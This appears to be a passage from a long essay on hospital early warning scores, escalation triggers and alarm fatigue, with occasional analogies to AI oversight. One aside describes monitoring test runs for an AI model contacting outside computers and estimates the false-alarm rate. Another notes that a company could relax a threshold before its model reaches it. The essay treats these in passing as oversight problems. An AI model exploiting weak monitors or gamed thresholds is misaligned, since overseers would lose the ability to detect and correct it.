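The six charts differed in too many ways to show which features mattered. Christofidis (2015) therefore varied the features separately in *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach*. In one experiment, 188 novices each looked at 64 charts on a computer. Half of the charts contained a single abnormal reading, and participants had to click on it, or on a button marked "normal" if they saw nothing wrong. Some charts used colour to show how many points each reading scored where the reading appeared, while others put the scoring key in a separate table. A random half of the participants saw charts with the scores already filled in, and the rest saw charts without them.

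| What participants saw | Time saved by colour | Errors avoided by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Scores missing | 3.94 seconds | 2.24 percentage points |
| Scores filled in | 0.69 seconds | No significant difference |

Participants who had the scores were also faster and more accurate overall, which fits the prediction that a ready-made total works well as a cue. But the charts showed the points for each vital sign as well as the total, so participants could use the points to find the abnormal reading. Because no patient had more than one abnormal reading, the experiment did not test the cases that scores are designed for, such as Patient A's.

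In another experiment, 47 novices did the scoring themselves. Each stood beside a mannequin in a hospital bed and worked out 162 totals on three versions of the chart. Two versions had rows for writing down the points for each vital sign, and the third had only a space for the total. People were 6 to 8 seconds faster without the rows, and got about 4% of totals wrong, compared with about 7% with them. This was the opposite of what Christofidis expected, and probably happened because the rows made people look back and forth across the page.

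On the charts with rows, where the researchers could see each step, people more often gave a vital sign the wrong number of points (in about 5% of sets of observations) than added the points up wrongly (about 2%). Scoring was slower and less accurate for sicker patients, presumably because a healthy patient's points are nearly all zeros. On two of the three charts, people underestimated totals more often than they overestimated them. Mistakes were typically about one point, which would be enough to matter for Patient A.

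These novices worked in a quiet room with no other patients, so the 4% to 7% probably understates errors on a ward. Connell and colleagues' figure of up to 29% is far higher. Software could prevent mistakes in looking up and adding points, but not in measuring or typing in a reading.

Christofidis compared different ways of presenting a score, so these experiments don't settle whether a single reading prompts action more reliably than a score. Clicking on an abnormal reading is also very different from waking a doctor at three in the morning. The experiments do show that presentation affects how well people notice abnormal readings, and that staff are poor judges of which presentation works. Most health professionals in one survey said they found it easier to spot deterioration when blood pressure and pulse shared a graph. When Christofidis and colleagues tested this, overlapping graphs made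 both experienced nurses and novices slower and more error-prone. Asking managers which trigger they find clearest may be just as unreliable a way to choose one.

### Trials on real wards

Acting on a trigger takes hospital staff time and can embarrass them, but a patient can die if they ignore it. One of the few randomised trials in this setting was MERIT, in which researchers introduced a medical emergency team at some of 23 Australian hospitals and compared them with the others. Staff were to call the team when a patient met its criteria. Bucknall, Considine and colleagues recount in *Prioritising Responses Of Nurses To deteriorating patient Observations (PRONTO)* that having a team didn't reduce the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Further analysis showed that staff at hospitals with a team had often failed to call it for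 patients who met the criteria.

Failures like these make it hard to tell whether the team helped. Suppose a visit from the team would prevent 20% of bad outcomes, but staff call it for only 27% of the patients who qualify. If those patients are typical, bad outcomes would fall by about 5%. A trial would need roughly 14 times as many patients to detect that reduction as to detect the full 20%, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the effect size. MERIT's result is therefore compatible with either a useless team or a useful one that saw too few patients.

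The 27% figure comes from Bucknall and colleagues' own trial, PRONTO, which tested whether supporting nurses would get them to act on triggers more often. It covered 36 wards at four hospitals in Victoria. Nurses had to take a full set of vital signs at least every eight hours, and hospital policy specified whom to call when readings crossed set limits. Less serious readings required a review by the ward's nurses and the patient's doctors, while more serious ones required a call to the medical emergency team or the cardiac arrest team.

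All 36 wards received the guideline through their nurse managers, as usual. Eighteen, chosen at random, also got six months of help. A hospital facilitator spent five hours a week on each of these wards, giving classes, discussing cases with individual nurses and reporting back on how the ward was doing. Two of the ward's own nurses also had a day each fortnight for this work. The researchers compared records from randomly chosen days before the programme and six and twelve months later.

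Nurses were taking the readings, but staff usually did not make the calls. More than 90% of the records showed at least one measurement every eight hours, and more than 80% had at least one complete set in that time. Of 2,680 patient-days on which a reading met the criteria, only 719 (26.8%) had a call for a local review or the medical emergency team. Four more had a call for the cardiac arrest team. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that staff would follow the policy about half the time.

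Most of these triggers were very concrete and the policy made calling mandatory, so concrete wording is clearly not enough to get people to act. However, the overall rate combines mild and severe triggers, and severity made a large difference in Adelaide. Some decisions not to call may also have been reasonable, since a nurse might have given oxygen, watched the reading return to normal and seen no need for a doctor. PRONTO could also count only what staff had written down.

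At six months, calls had increased on the wards with facilitators. The odds of a correct escalation were 1.47 times what they had been, which would raise a rate from 25% to about 33%. By twelve months the improvement had faded. More importantly, the change was not significantly greater than on the ordinary wards at either point, and the researchers had randomised the wards to make that comparison.

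At six months, the wards with facilitators had improved 1.24 times as much as the others, measured in odds, but the difference was not statistically significant (99% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.30). Starting from a call rate of 27%, that interval covers everything from a fall to 20% to a rise to 46%. For the serious triggers that required the medical emergency team, the interval was so wide (0.22 to 5.63) that the trial provides almost no evidence about them.

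The effects on patients are just as hard to interpret. By twelve months, the average stay had shortened by about two days more on wards with facilitators than on wards without them, but death rates had changed more favourably on the wards without them. These results do not establish that facilitators save money or cause deaths, because the study recorded only 187 deaths, the two groups of wards had somewhat different patients, and the researchers looked at several outcomes.

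PRONTO suggests that not knowing the rule is only part of the problem. Classes and reminders should help nurses who have forgotten the limits or never learned them, but they do less for a nurse who expects the call to annoy a doctor. Bucknall and colleagues cite studies in which nurses faced heavy workloads and hospital hierarchies, and feared criticism or escalating without approval. In one study, nurses got around the ward's doctors by manipulating vital signs so that they could call the outside team directly. They had already decided that the patient needed help and used the number as permission to call, which is the opposite of counting 30 breaths instead of 31 to avoid calling.

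Much of the benefit of a concrete trigger may come from giving staff a way to justify the call. It is easier to tell an irritable consultant "The pulse is 145 and the policy says I have to call" than "I'm worried". Laboratory studies of memory would not detect this benefit, because participants don't have to justify pressing a spacebar. PRONTO can't measure it either, because both groups of wards used the same triggers.

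### Scores against usual care

*Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) brought together 21 systematic reviews of early warning scores, covering 343 studies. These scores are good at identifying patients in danger. In emergency departments, the original National Early Warning Score had an AUROC of 0.88 for death within 24 hours, which means that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't about 88% of the time. For death at any time during the hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.77.

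Whether using the scores saves lives is much less certain. One meta-analysis found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals introduced them, but most of its studies were not randomised, so other improvements made at the same time could explain the difference. The randomised evidence showed no clear reduction in unplanned admissions to intensive care and no consistent reduction in cardiac arrests. Several of the reviews recommended larger randomised trials that report how often staff followed the escalation protocol. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a trial found no benefit because the score was bad or because staff ignored it.

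Even a well-run trial comparing a score with usual care wouldn't isolate the effect of the alert's wording. *Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards* (Kyriacos, Jelsma and colleagues, 2015) randomised hospital wards in South Africa to one type of chart or the other. Unless the standard charts had equally clear limits and instructions, switching to a score changes much more than the wording. New systems usually come with training, too. *PRONTO* held the triggers constant and varied the support, so it didn't test the wording either.

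The laboratory experiments isolate the effect of wording, but participants lose nothing by acting. Acting has real drawbacks for staff in the ward trials, which don't compare wordings. A trial that compared wordings on real wards would be fairly easy to run where software already calculates the score. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* describes one such system in a group of four hospitals. Staff type readings into a tablet, which calculates the total and displays the relevant advice from the hospital's escalation policy. The study evaluated how well staff kept to the schedule for taking observations, but researchers could use the same tablets to test wording.

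The software would use the same rule to pick out patients on every ward and require the same call to the same team. The tablet would name the most abnormal reading on some wards, chosen at random, and show the total on others. Nurses on a third group of wards could receive all the readings and an instruction to call if they judged the risk to be high. The researchers would count calls for all the patients the software picked out, including those whose nurses never made a judgement.

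Such a trial could be smaller than PRONTO, which had nearly 900 triggered patient-days in each of its three rounds. Suppose one wording led to calls for 27% of patients and another for 40%, the same 13-point gap as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. With PRONTO's allowance for similarities between patients on the same ward, the trial would need about 410 triggered patient-days for each wording to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller increase, from 27% to 35%, would take about 1,050 for each wording, still fewer in total than in PRONTO.

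AI developers couldn't run the same trial on their own decisions. Even with no allowance for similarity between cases, detecting the 13-point gap would take about 540 decisions, or 27 years for a developer that makes 20 a year. Developers could get answers sooner by running exercises in which managers respond to invented test results under differently worded policies, although the managers wouldn't have to cancel a real launch.

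## What hospital records show about triggers that fired

Triggers fire on hospital wards every day, and staff record much of what happens next. These records can't isolate the effect of wording, but they show how often staff act on triggers from real patients rather than invented test results.

Flabouris and colleagues reviewed the full hospital stays of 206 patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, about three months after it adopted its chart of single readings. They counted 3,440 triggers, and four in five patients had at least one. Doctors there can write on a patient's chart that a particular reading need not lead to a call. Among the triggers that doctors hadn't modified, no call followed 77.5% in the lowest tier, 64.8% in the middle tier and 40% in the highest.

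### The same chart, trigger by trigger

Results vary even more between individual triggers. The table shows the share of unmodified triggers that led to a call, calculated from the study's counts, with the range of readings in brackets.

| Reading | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 14% of 271 (21–25) | 45% of 58 (26–30) | 57% of 21 (above 30) |
| Fast pulse | 19% of 264 (100–120) | 46% of 59 (120–140) | 100% of 13 (above 140) |
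| High systolic pressure | 21% of 122 (170–180) | 35% of 122 (180–200) | 55% of 29 (above 200) |
| Low systolic pressure | – | 20% of 159 (90–100) | 61% of 59 (below 90) |
| Low oxygen saturation | 12% of 406 (90–94%) | – | 35% of 34 (below 90%) |
| Pain score | 49% of 314 (5–7) | 55% of 66 (8–10) | – |

Staff were about four times as likely to call for help when a patient's breathing rate was above 30 as when it was between 21 and 25, although a nurse counts both in the same way. With modified triggers included, the rates were 29% and 9%. The higher limit marks sicker patients, fires less often (41 cases against 422) and brings a different response. Some lowest-tier calls may also have been made but not recorded, because a nurse can mention a patient to a senior colleague on the same ward without writing it down, whereas a visit from the emergency team is hard to leave out of the notes.

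The tier doesn't fully explain how often staff called. They called for about a fifth of systolic pressures between 90 and 100, which require a review by the admitting team, and about a fifth of those between 170 and 180, which require only a senior ward nurse. Within the highest tier, where every trigger requires the same emergency team, they called for all 13 very fast pulses but only 12 of the 34 very low oxygen readings. This might be because a nurse can often raise a patient's oxygen level without help. These numbers are small, and several triggers may come from the same patient.

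Connell and colleagues found a similar pattern in their emergency department, where every trigger required the same response. The odds that staff escalated care were about 12 times as high when the abnormal reading was a systolic pressure below 90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 119, so the true difference could be slight.

The response to pain is the hardest to reconcile with the view that objective triggers work best, because a pain score is the patient's own rating and nobody else can check it. In Adelaide, severe pain and a systolic pressure of 90 to 100 both required a review by the admitting team. Staff called for one after 52% of the severe pain triggers and 12% of the blood pressure triggers. Part of that gap arose because doctors had modified 40% of the blood pressure triggers but only 4% of the pain triggers. When modified triggers are excluded, the gap is still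 large, at 55% against 20%.

There are several possible reasons. A patient in pain can ask for help repeatedly. The nurse may need a doctor to prescribe something stronger, so the call has an obvious purpose. A systolic pressure of 95, however, is normal for some people, and the patient may feel fine. Nurses may also be more likely to record a pain score when they already intend to act on it. The contrast suggests that a patient's demands and an obvious remedy can matter more than whether the reading is objective, but it doesn't show that subjective triggers work better in general.

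Staff probably also recorded the four "worried" triggers only because they had decided to call. Other events may have gone unrecorded because they have no regular place in a nurse's round. Chest pain, significant bleeding, seizures and low urine output were all triggers on the chart, but none appears in the records of these 206 stays. The patients' median age was 72, so it is hard to believe that none had chest pain. Nurses probably filled in pulse and blood pressure routinely but noted events like chest pain some other way or not at all, so an auditor could miss even a concrete trigger that had fired.

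### When doctors switch a trigger off

A trigger can also fail to produce the usual call without anybody ignoring it, because doctors can modify it so that the call is no longer required. Doctors in Adelaide had modified 31% of all the triggers in this way, including 27% in the least serious tier and 42% in the most serious. In a separate group of 416 patients, whom Flabouris and colleagues observed for 24 hours each, doctors had modified 23 of the 34 triggers in the most serious tier.

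Doctors often have good reasons to modify a trigger. Someone with chronic lung disease may live with an oxygen level that would be alarming in anyone else, and a dying patient may not want the emergency team. Among patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, 71% had at least one modified trigger, compared with 31% of other patients. Modification also moves the judgement from a nurse in the middle of the night to a doctor who knows the patient and has to put the decision in writing. Ideally the doctor modifies the trigger before it first fires. The study's figures don't show how often doctors did so, or how often they changed the limits only after repeated calls.

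A hospital's action rate is easy to misread when doctors can modify the triggers. Of the 285 highest-tier triggers, 99 led to a call, 66 did not, and doctors had modified the other 120. The action rate is 60% excluding the modified triggers and 35% including them. If doctors had also modified half of the 66 triggers that went unanswered, the first figure would have risen to 75% without any additional calls. A company could improve its compliance record in the same way by relaxing a threshold shortly before its model reached it.

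Doctors can modify scores too. At Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen, which uses a score based on the British one, doctors can lower the oxygen limit for a patient whose oxygen level is always low. The reading then adds fewer points, but the total can still reach the cut-off if the patient's other readings get worse. By contrast, when a doctor in Adelaide switches off a single-reading trigger, that reading no longer counts towards anything.

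Modifying triggers too rarely also causes problems. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) synthesizes 18 interview and observation studies. Staff in several hospitals described patients whose usual readings kept setting off the warning system. In one Irish hospital, doctors rarely adjusted the limits, so nurses had to keep reporting readings that were normal for the patient. Other staff ignored the score for such patients. If those hospitals audited their triggers, they would record these cases as failures, while Adelaide records such cases as modifications.

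### How staff respond to scores

Staff don't reliably follow computed scores either. *Early warning score challenges and opportunities in the care of deteriorating patients* (Petersen, 2018) reviewed 144 serious adverse events at Bispebjerg in the first half of 2013: 77 unplanned admissions to intensive care, 51 cardiac arrests and 16 unexpected deaths. Staff had fully followed the protocol in the 24 hours before the event in only 12 cases. In five of those, the score never reached 2, so the protocol required only routine monitoring. The other seven were among the 138 patients who did need a response.

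Full compliance is a harsh standard because it includes taking every set of observations on time, which staff did in only 28 of the 144 cases. They did better on individual steps, with nurses telling the on-call doctor about a score of 3 or more, as required, in 75 of 130 cases (58%). At 6 or more, a doctor had to assess the patient urgently, and the records showed an adequate response in 44 of 106 cases (42%). At 9 or more, the patient needed a senior doctor or the emergency team, and 34 of 71 patients (48%) got the required response. Unlike in Adelaide, compliance didn't improve as scores rose, but the required response also became more demanding at each step.

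Dutch nurses did somewhat better. Leenen and Mondria (2024), in *Variation in nurses' compliance with an Early Warning Score protocol*, followed 210 patients on three wards of a large teaching hospital, where nurses had to consult a doctor or the rapid response team if a patient scored 3 or more. Of the 73 patients who reached that score, 50 had a recorded consultation for their first such score. The rate was 85% for patients who had complications during their stay and 55% for the rest. Nurses may have recognised which patients were really in trouble, but a consultation can also lead to the diagnosis of a complication.

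The Dutch study also shows a weakness of scores that single readings don't share. The hospital's software produced a score only if staff entered every required reading, and 29% of the sets were incomplete. Breathing rate was missing most often. A nurse who skipped it could still see that a patient's pulse was 145, but the software would produce no score. An audit of responses to high scores leaves these patients out. *Imperfect Implementation of an Early Warning Scoring System* (Niegsch, Fabritius and Anhøj, 2013) found that staff in another Danish hospital had recorded every element of the score for 77% of 132 patients, and had observed and managed 58% correctly.

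Software that calculates a score doesn't ensure that staff act on it. Nurses in Portsmouth, England, entered readings into handheld devices, which calculated the total and displayed how soon to repeat the observations. Hands, Reid and colleagues (2013), in *Patterns in the recording of vital signs and early warning scores*, analysed 950,043 sets of vital signs from one year. A score of 9 or more required another set within half an hour. Staff recorded nothing more for at least six hours in 31% of cases when a patient had such a score late in the evening, compared with 13% in the morning.

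These nurses didn't have to add up a score or remember an instruction, so neither task explains the failure. Staff may have had more urgent work, or they may have watched a patient on a continuous monitor without entering the readings. The cue could matter too, because nurses see a high score when the device displays it, but half an hour later there may be nothing to show them that the next set of observations is due. Observations across the hospital peaked at around 6 a.m. and 9 p.m., near the end and the start of the night shift, so routine seems to have strongly influenced when nurses took them.

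*A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* (Ede, Pickworth and colleagues, 2025) examined 390 English patients who had scored at least 7. Staff followed the local escalation policy for 72% of the 50 patients who went to intensive care and later died, but for only 43% of the 340 who survived without intensive care. The researchers concluded that staff were making judgements about risk that the score didn't capture. That is plausible, but the patients who died also had higher scores (a median of 9 against 8) and had reached intensive care, which required a referral, so the gap is partly a result of how the researchers chose the groups.

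A low action rate is less worrying if staff choose well which triggers to act on, but in the Adelaide records they don't seem to have saved their calls for the patients who were going to die. Among patients who had a highest-tier trigger, staff missed at least one call for 8 of the 21 who died (38%) and 22 of the 64 who survived (34%). Across all patients, those who died were more likely to have had a highest-tier trigger that staff left unanswered (28% against 12%), but they were also about twice as likely to have had a highest-tier trigger at all. Nearly all of those who died had an order against resuscitation by the time they died, so in some cases another emergency call might have achieved little.

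### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The Adelaide and Copenhagen studies counted different things, so Adelaide's 60% for the highest tier and Copenhagen's 42% for scores of 6 or more don't show that single readings are acted on more reliably than scores. The choice of what to count can change the answer completely. The table includes two rates for Adelaide that count patients instead of triggers.

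| Hospital and trigger | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, highest tier | Unmodified triggers that led to a call | 60% |
| Adelaide, highest tier | Patients with a trigger who had at least one call | 73% |
| Adelaide, lowest tier | Unmodified triggers that led to a call | 22% |
| Adelaide, lowest tier | Patients with a trigger who had at least one call | 60% |
| Copenhagen, score of 3 or more | Adverse events before which a nurse told the doctor | 58% |
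| Netherlands, score of 3 or more | Patients whose first such score led to a consultation | 68% |

In Adelaide, the gap between the highest and lowest tiers is 38 percentage points when counted by trigger and 13 when counted by patient. The 153 patients with lowest-tier triggers had about 15 each, which gave them many chances to get at least one call but also to add to the count of missed triggers. A nurse who reports a breathing rate of 22 in the morning and sees the same rate at noon may reasonably not report it again, but the noon reading still counts as a missed trigger. Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019) observed English wards for 55 hours for *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* and saw this happen with scores. Staff often didn't escalate again if a patient's observations were still abnormal but no worse.

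Reviews that include only patients who had a serious adverse event make staff look less compliant than they are. Suppose 100 patients reach a score of 6 and staff respond properly to 70 of them. If 20% of those 70 go on to have a serious adverse event, and 40% of the other 30 do, there will be 26 events. A review of those events will find a proper response in 14 of them, or 54%, when the true rate was 70%. The more effective the response, the larger the underestimate. This bias affects the Copenhagen figures but not those from Adelaide or the Netherlands, where researchers included patients regardless of outcome.

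The standards for a response also differ. The Copenhagen reviewers judged whether the response was adequate, while Leenen and Mondria only looked for a note that someone had consulted a doctor, because the records didn't show whether the consultation happened within the required 30 minutes. Some standards also become stricter as a patient gets worse. Dutch nurses repeated the observations on time after 78% of low scores and 26% of scores of 2 or more, but the higher scores required three further sets within 24 hours instead of one.

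Comparing responses at one hospital before and after it switched trigger types could avoid some of these problems. Bispebjerg replaced single-reading criteria with its score in May 2012, but Petersen's review begins in January 2013. *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system* (Sørensen and Petersen, 2015) covers emergency team calls at the hospital only from December 2013 to August 2014. Neither study has figures from before the change, so they can't show whether staff became more or less likely to act.

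Even a good before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the score with the effect of the training that came with it, and the two rules would pick out different patients. A partial remedy would be to apply both rules to all the recorded readings from both periods and compare how often staff called for help for patients who met both.

### How often each system fires

In *Predicting clinical deterioration with Q-ADDS compared to NEWS, Between the Flags*, Campbell, Conway and colleagues applied several rules to the same readings from 224,912 admissions to a Chicago hospital between 2008 and 2018. Between the Flags is the single-reading system from New South Wales, and NEWS is the original British score. Both have an early alert, which calls for a review on the ward, and a more serious one, which calls for the emergency team. In the version of NEWS in this table, the early alert also fires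 when any single reading scores 3. Deterioration here means a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward.

| | Between the Flags | NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| **Early alert** | | |
| Observation sets that set it off | 41% | 13% |
| Sets in the 24 hours before deterioration that it caught | 66% | 49% |
| Alerts that came within 24 hours of deterioration | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| **Emergency team alert** | | |
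| Observation sets that set it off | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Sets in the 24 hours before deterioration that it caught | 19% | 24% |
| Alerts that came within 24 hours of deterioration | 5.7% | 8.4% |

The single-reading system set off about three times as many early alerts as the score-based system, but only slightly more emergency alerts. Two hospitals could therefore have very different numbers of ward-level alerts because one uses single readings and the other a score. If nurses respond less to triggers that fire all the time, comparing the two hospitals would make single readings look worse even if their wording made nurses more likely to respond.

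The cut-off can matter more than the type of system. Campbell and colleagues also tested a Queensland score in which a single very abnormal reading triggers an emergency team call. Lowering its systolic pressure limit from 90 to 80 cut emergency alerts by 45%, and the share of dangerous readings it caught fell from 17% to 14%.

These figures also show how often staff would have to act on each system's alerts for the two to do equally well. At the emergency level, NEWS caught 24% of the observation sets that came shortly before a deterioration, and Between the Flags caught 19%. If staff acted on 60% of the single-reading alerts from Between the Flags, they would need to act on only 47.5% of the NEWS alerts to respond to as many of those sets. For early alerts the advantage is reversed, and staff would have to act on NEWS alerts about 1.35 times as often as on single-reading alerts. Single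 readings also have the disadvantage of producing more false alarms, each of which takes up staff time.

The Royal College of Physicians' analysis of single red scores found that responding to them added a lot of work and caught few extra cases. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* reports similar figures for a 24-bed ward of frail older patients. If staff also had to respond to any single reading that scored 3, they would detect about one more true event every ten days, but they would have to answer around 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2014) compared patients who had the same total score with and without a single reading that scored 3, and concluded that the total was the more important guide to risk.

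However, scores don't always predict outcomes better than single readings. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* reports that every NEWS2 cut-off and the single-reading system predicted outcomes poorly in 1,586 emergency patients. The single-reading system had the strongest association with death, and NEWS2 totals above 4 had the strongest association with admission to intensive care. Triage nurses had already put all these patients in the two most urgent categories, which left less variation for any rule to detect.

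### Calls that no trigger required

Staff often call for help when no trigger has fired. At a London hospital trust, staff were meant to call the rapid response team for a NEWS total of 5 or more, or a single reading that scored 3. Buttle, Parulekar and Glover (2018), in *Detecting acute deterioration in hospital*, found that 1,240 of the team's 2,742 reviews over three months were of patients who met neither condition. Most didn't need intensive care, but the team admitted 31 who had shown no earlier high score and hadn't just had an operation. These 31 were about a tenth of all the patients the team admitted.

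In *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*, Ede, Kent and colleagues (2024) observed 151 escalations in two English hospital trusts and found that concern about the score had prompted 74 of them. The others began with problems such as bleeding, infection or chest pain. So on these wards, judgement led people to act about as often as the score did. The figures don't show how often a nurse was equally concerned but didn't call, because the researcher mostly shadowed people who receive such calls and would not have seen those cases.

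Some calls that count as compliance may be worth little. The same researcher saw staff report high scores for patients they weren't worried about, because the protocol required it. During the earlier observations on English wards, one nurse realised that the visitors were interested in the score and tapped a doctor on the shoulder to mention a few abnormal readings. An auditor would record a trigger and a response. A trigger that relies on judgement has an advantage here, because staff who call out of worry at least believe that the patient needs help.

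### Why staff say they don't call

Unclear instructions are one reason staff give for not escalating, but far from the most common one. O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, which included 599 staff in seven countries. In four of the studies, staff said a lack of clear policies left them unsure when to call or whom. One American nurse wanted "clearer-cut criteria" for calling the team, and said colleagues wondered how bad a patient had to get first. In six studies, staff didn't know the policy well, which is at least as much a training problem as a wording problem.

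Other reasons came up more often. Staff in eight studies mentioned staff shortages, and in six they thought the response team was too busy. Hierarchy was a barrier in eight studies, including cases where a patient's own doctor was angry that a nurse had bypassed them. Fear of a reprimand or of looking foolish was a barrier in seven. Some staff were too confident that they could cope alone, and others doubted that they had understood what they were seeing.

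The interviews show that many obstacles remain after a hospital has written its triggers clearly. However, the number of studies that mention a reason doesn't measure how many calls it prevented. Most of these hospitals also had definite calling criteria, so the staff had less cause to complain about vagueness than people who must decide whether a risk is "high".

*Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* (Petersen, Rasmussen and Rydahl-Hansen, 2017), one of the 18 studies, drew on focus groups with 18 nurses at the Copenhagen hospital. The nurses generally didn't tell doctors about scores between 3 and 6, though the protocol required it. They said that there were too many such patients, that they felt able to manage without a doctor, and that the doctor seldom changed the treatment. They also said they never called the emergency team because of the score itself.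 They called when a patient needed more than the ward could provide, often after trying everything else, and many of them dreaded the team's attitude.

These nurses knew what the score required and treated it as advice, so a vague trigger doesn't explain why they didn't follow it. Some of their distrust was well founded. On the Danish score, breathing rates of 25 and 44 both get 3 points, so a rise from one to the other doesn't change the total, although any nurse would notice it. On the Adelaide chart, the same rise would move the patient from the lowest tier to the highest. Nurses also relied on signs that the Danish score doesn't include, such as skin colour and sweating.

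Experience may make people more willing to trust their own judgment over the protocol. In the emergency department that Connell and colleagues studied, nurses of intermediate competence were more likely to escalate care than either novices or experts. Novices might lack the confidence to escalate, and experts might feel they don't need to. However, the estimate is very imprecise, and the records don't include the nurses' reasons.

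Staff's fear of calling is partly linked to how a trigger is worded. English staff told Ede and colleagues that junior colleagues found it easier to escalate a patient with a raised score, and the researchers noted that other teams were sometimes harder to convince without clear objective signs. At one Australian hospital, the cards staff carried included "worried", so they could call on that basis alone, but one nurse said that colleagues were still afraid of being told off for wasting the emergency team's time. A more concrete trigger might have helped them, as might a team that didn't reprimand callers. An American nurse in the same synthesis explained that after a hostile response from the team, nurses "don't want to call again".

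## How false and frequent alarms reduce response

Nurses also become reluctant to respond to even a clear trigger when it keeps firing for no good reason. A hospital monitor sounds its alarm for a stopped heart when it detects no beat for five or six seconds, which is about as concrete as a condition can be. But *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) points out that brushing teeth can set off alarms like this.

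They also describe a patient whose death made the news in 2010. Several low heart rate alarms had sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. People with alarm fatigue respond more slowly or less often to alarms because many earlier ones needed no action. They may be worn out, but they can also have good reasons to ignore an alarm that is nearly always wrong.

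### Why most alarms can be false

The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alarm is the share of its alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on the alarm's sensitivity (the share of dangerous cases that set it off), its specificity (the share of safe cases that don't), and the base rate (the share of all cases that are dangerous).

For a true alarm, a case has to be dangerous and also set off the alarm, which happens in a fraction (sensitivity × base rate) of all checks. For a false alarm, a case has to be safe and set it off anyway, which happens in a fraction (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). The PPV is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

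PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose patients are in danger at 1% of checks, and an alarm has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. In 10,000 checks, 100 cases are dangerous and the alarm fires for 90 of them. It also fires for 10% of the 9,900 safe cases, which makes 990 false alarms. Although the alarm classifies 90% of cases correctly, only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, about 8%, are true, because safe cases far outnumber dangerous ones.

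If patients were in danger at 10% of checks, half the alarms would be true, but if they were in danger at only 0.1% of checks, fewer than 1% would be. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that the share of alarms that are true (the PPV) is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. The invented rule about an AI model that contacts a computer outside its test environment would have the same problem if software monitored the test runs. If 10 of 100,000 runs involved a real contact, and the software correctly classified 99% of runs with a contact and 99% of runs without one, engineers would get about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones.

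A stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous cases. The table assumes that readings from safe and dangerous cases follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the "low" cut-off gives the 90% figures above.

| Cut-off | Dangerous cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 safe cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 4,022 | 2% |
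| Low | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| High | 59 | 99 | 37% |
| Very high | 30 | 10 | 75% |

Reducing both kinds of error at once takes a measurement that better separates the two curves, not just a different cut-off. The lowest cut-off would protect the most patients if people answered every alarm, but in experiments they don't.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less willing to respond to later ones. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered either all the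 alarms or none.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is an odd strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), compared with 75% for answering them all.

The minority who answered either every alarm or none had the better strategy, provided they chose the right extreme. Answering is worthwhile whenever the PPV is above C/B, where B is the benefit of answering a true alarm and C is the burden of answering any alarm. At a PPV of 8%, staff should answer every alarm as long as the benefit of reaching a patient in danger is more than about 12 times the burden of a check. That is surely the case when a check takes a minute and a life may be at stake.

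Matching also changes which cut-off works best. Suppose hospital staff answered a random share of alarms equal to the PPV. With the low cut-off in the table, they would respond to 8% of the 90 dangerous cases it catches, or 7 to 8 patients. With the high cut-off, they would respond to 37% of 59, or about 22. The stricter alarm misses 31 more dangerous cases but gets help to about three times as many patients. Raising the cut-off again, to "very high", gains nothing more, because the alarm then catches too few cases. (This stretches the result, since Bliss and colleagues didn't test any alarm as unreliable as 8%.)

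### Alarms at the bedside

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as silent text, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. The share was 32% for ventricular fibrillation (in which the heart quivers instead of pumping), 67% for a stopped heart, and 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. A single patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms they judged. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

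Many of the true alarms were not useful either. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode by itself. Only 12 of these lasted the 30 seconds that would warrant treatment under the guidelines. Another patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

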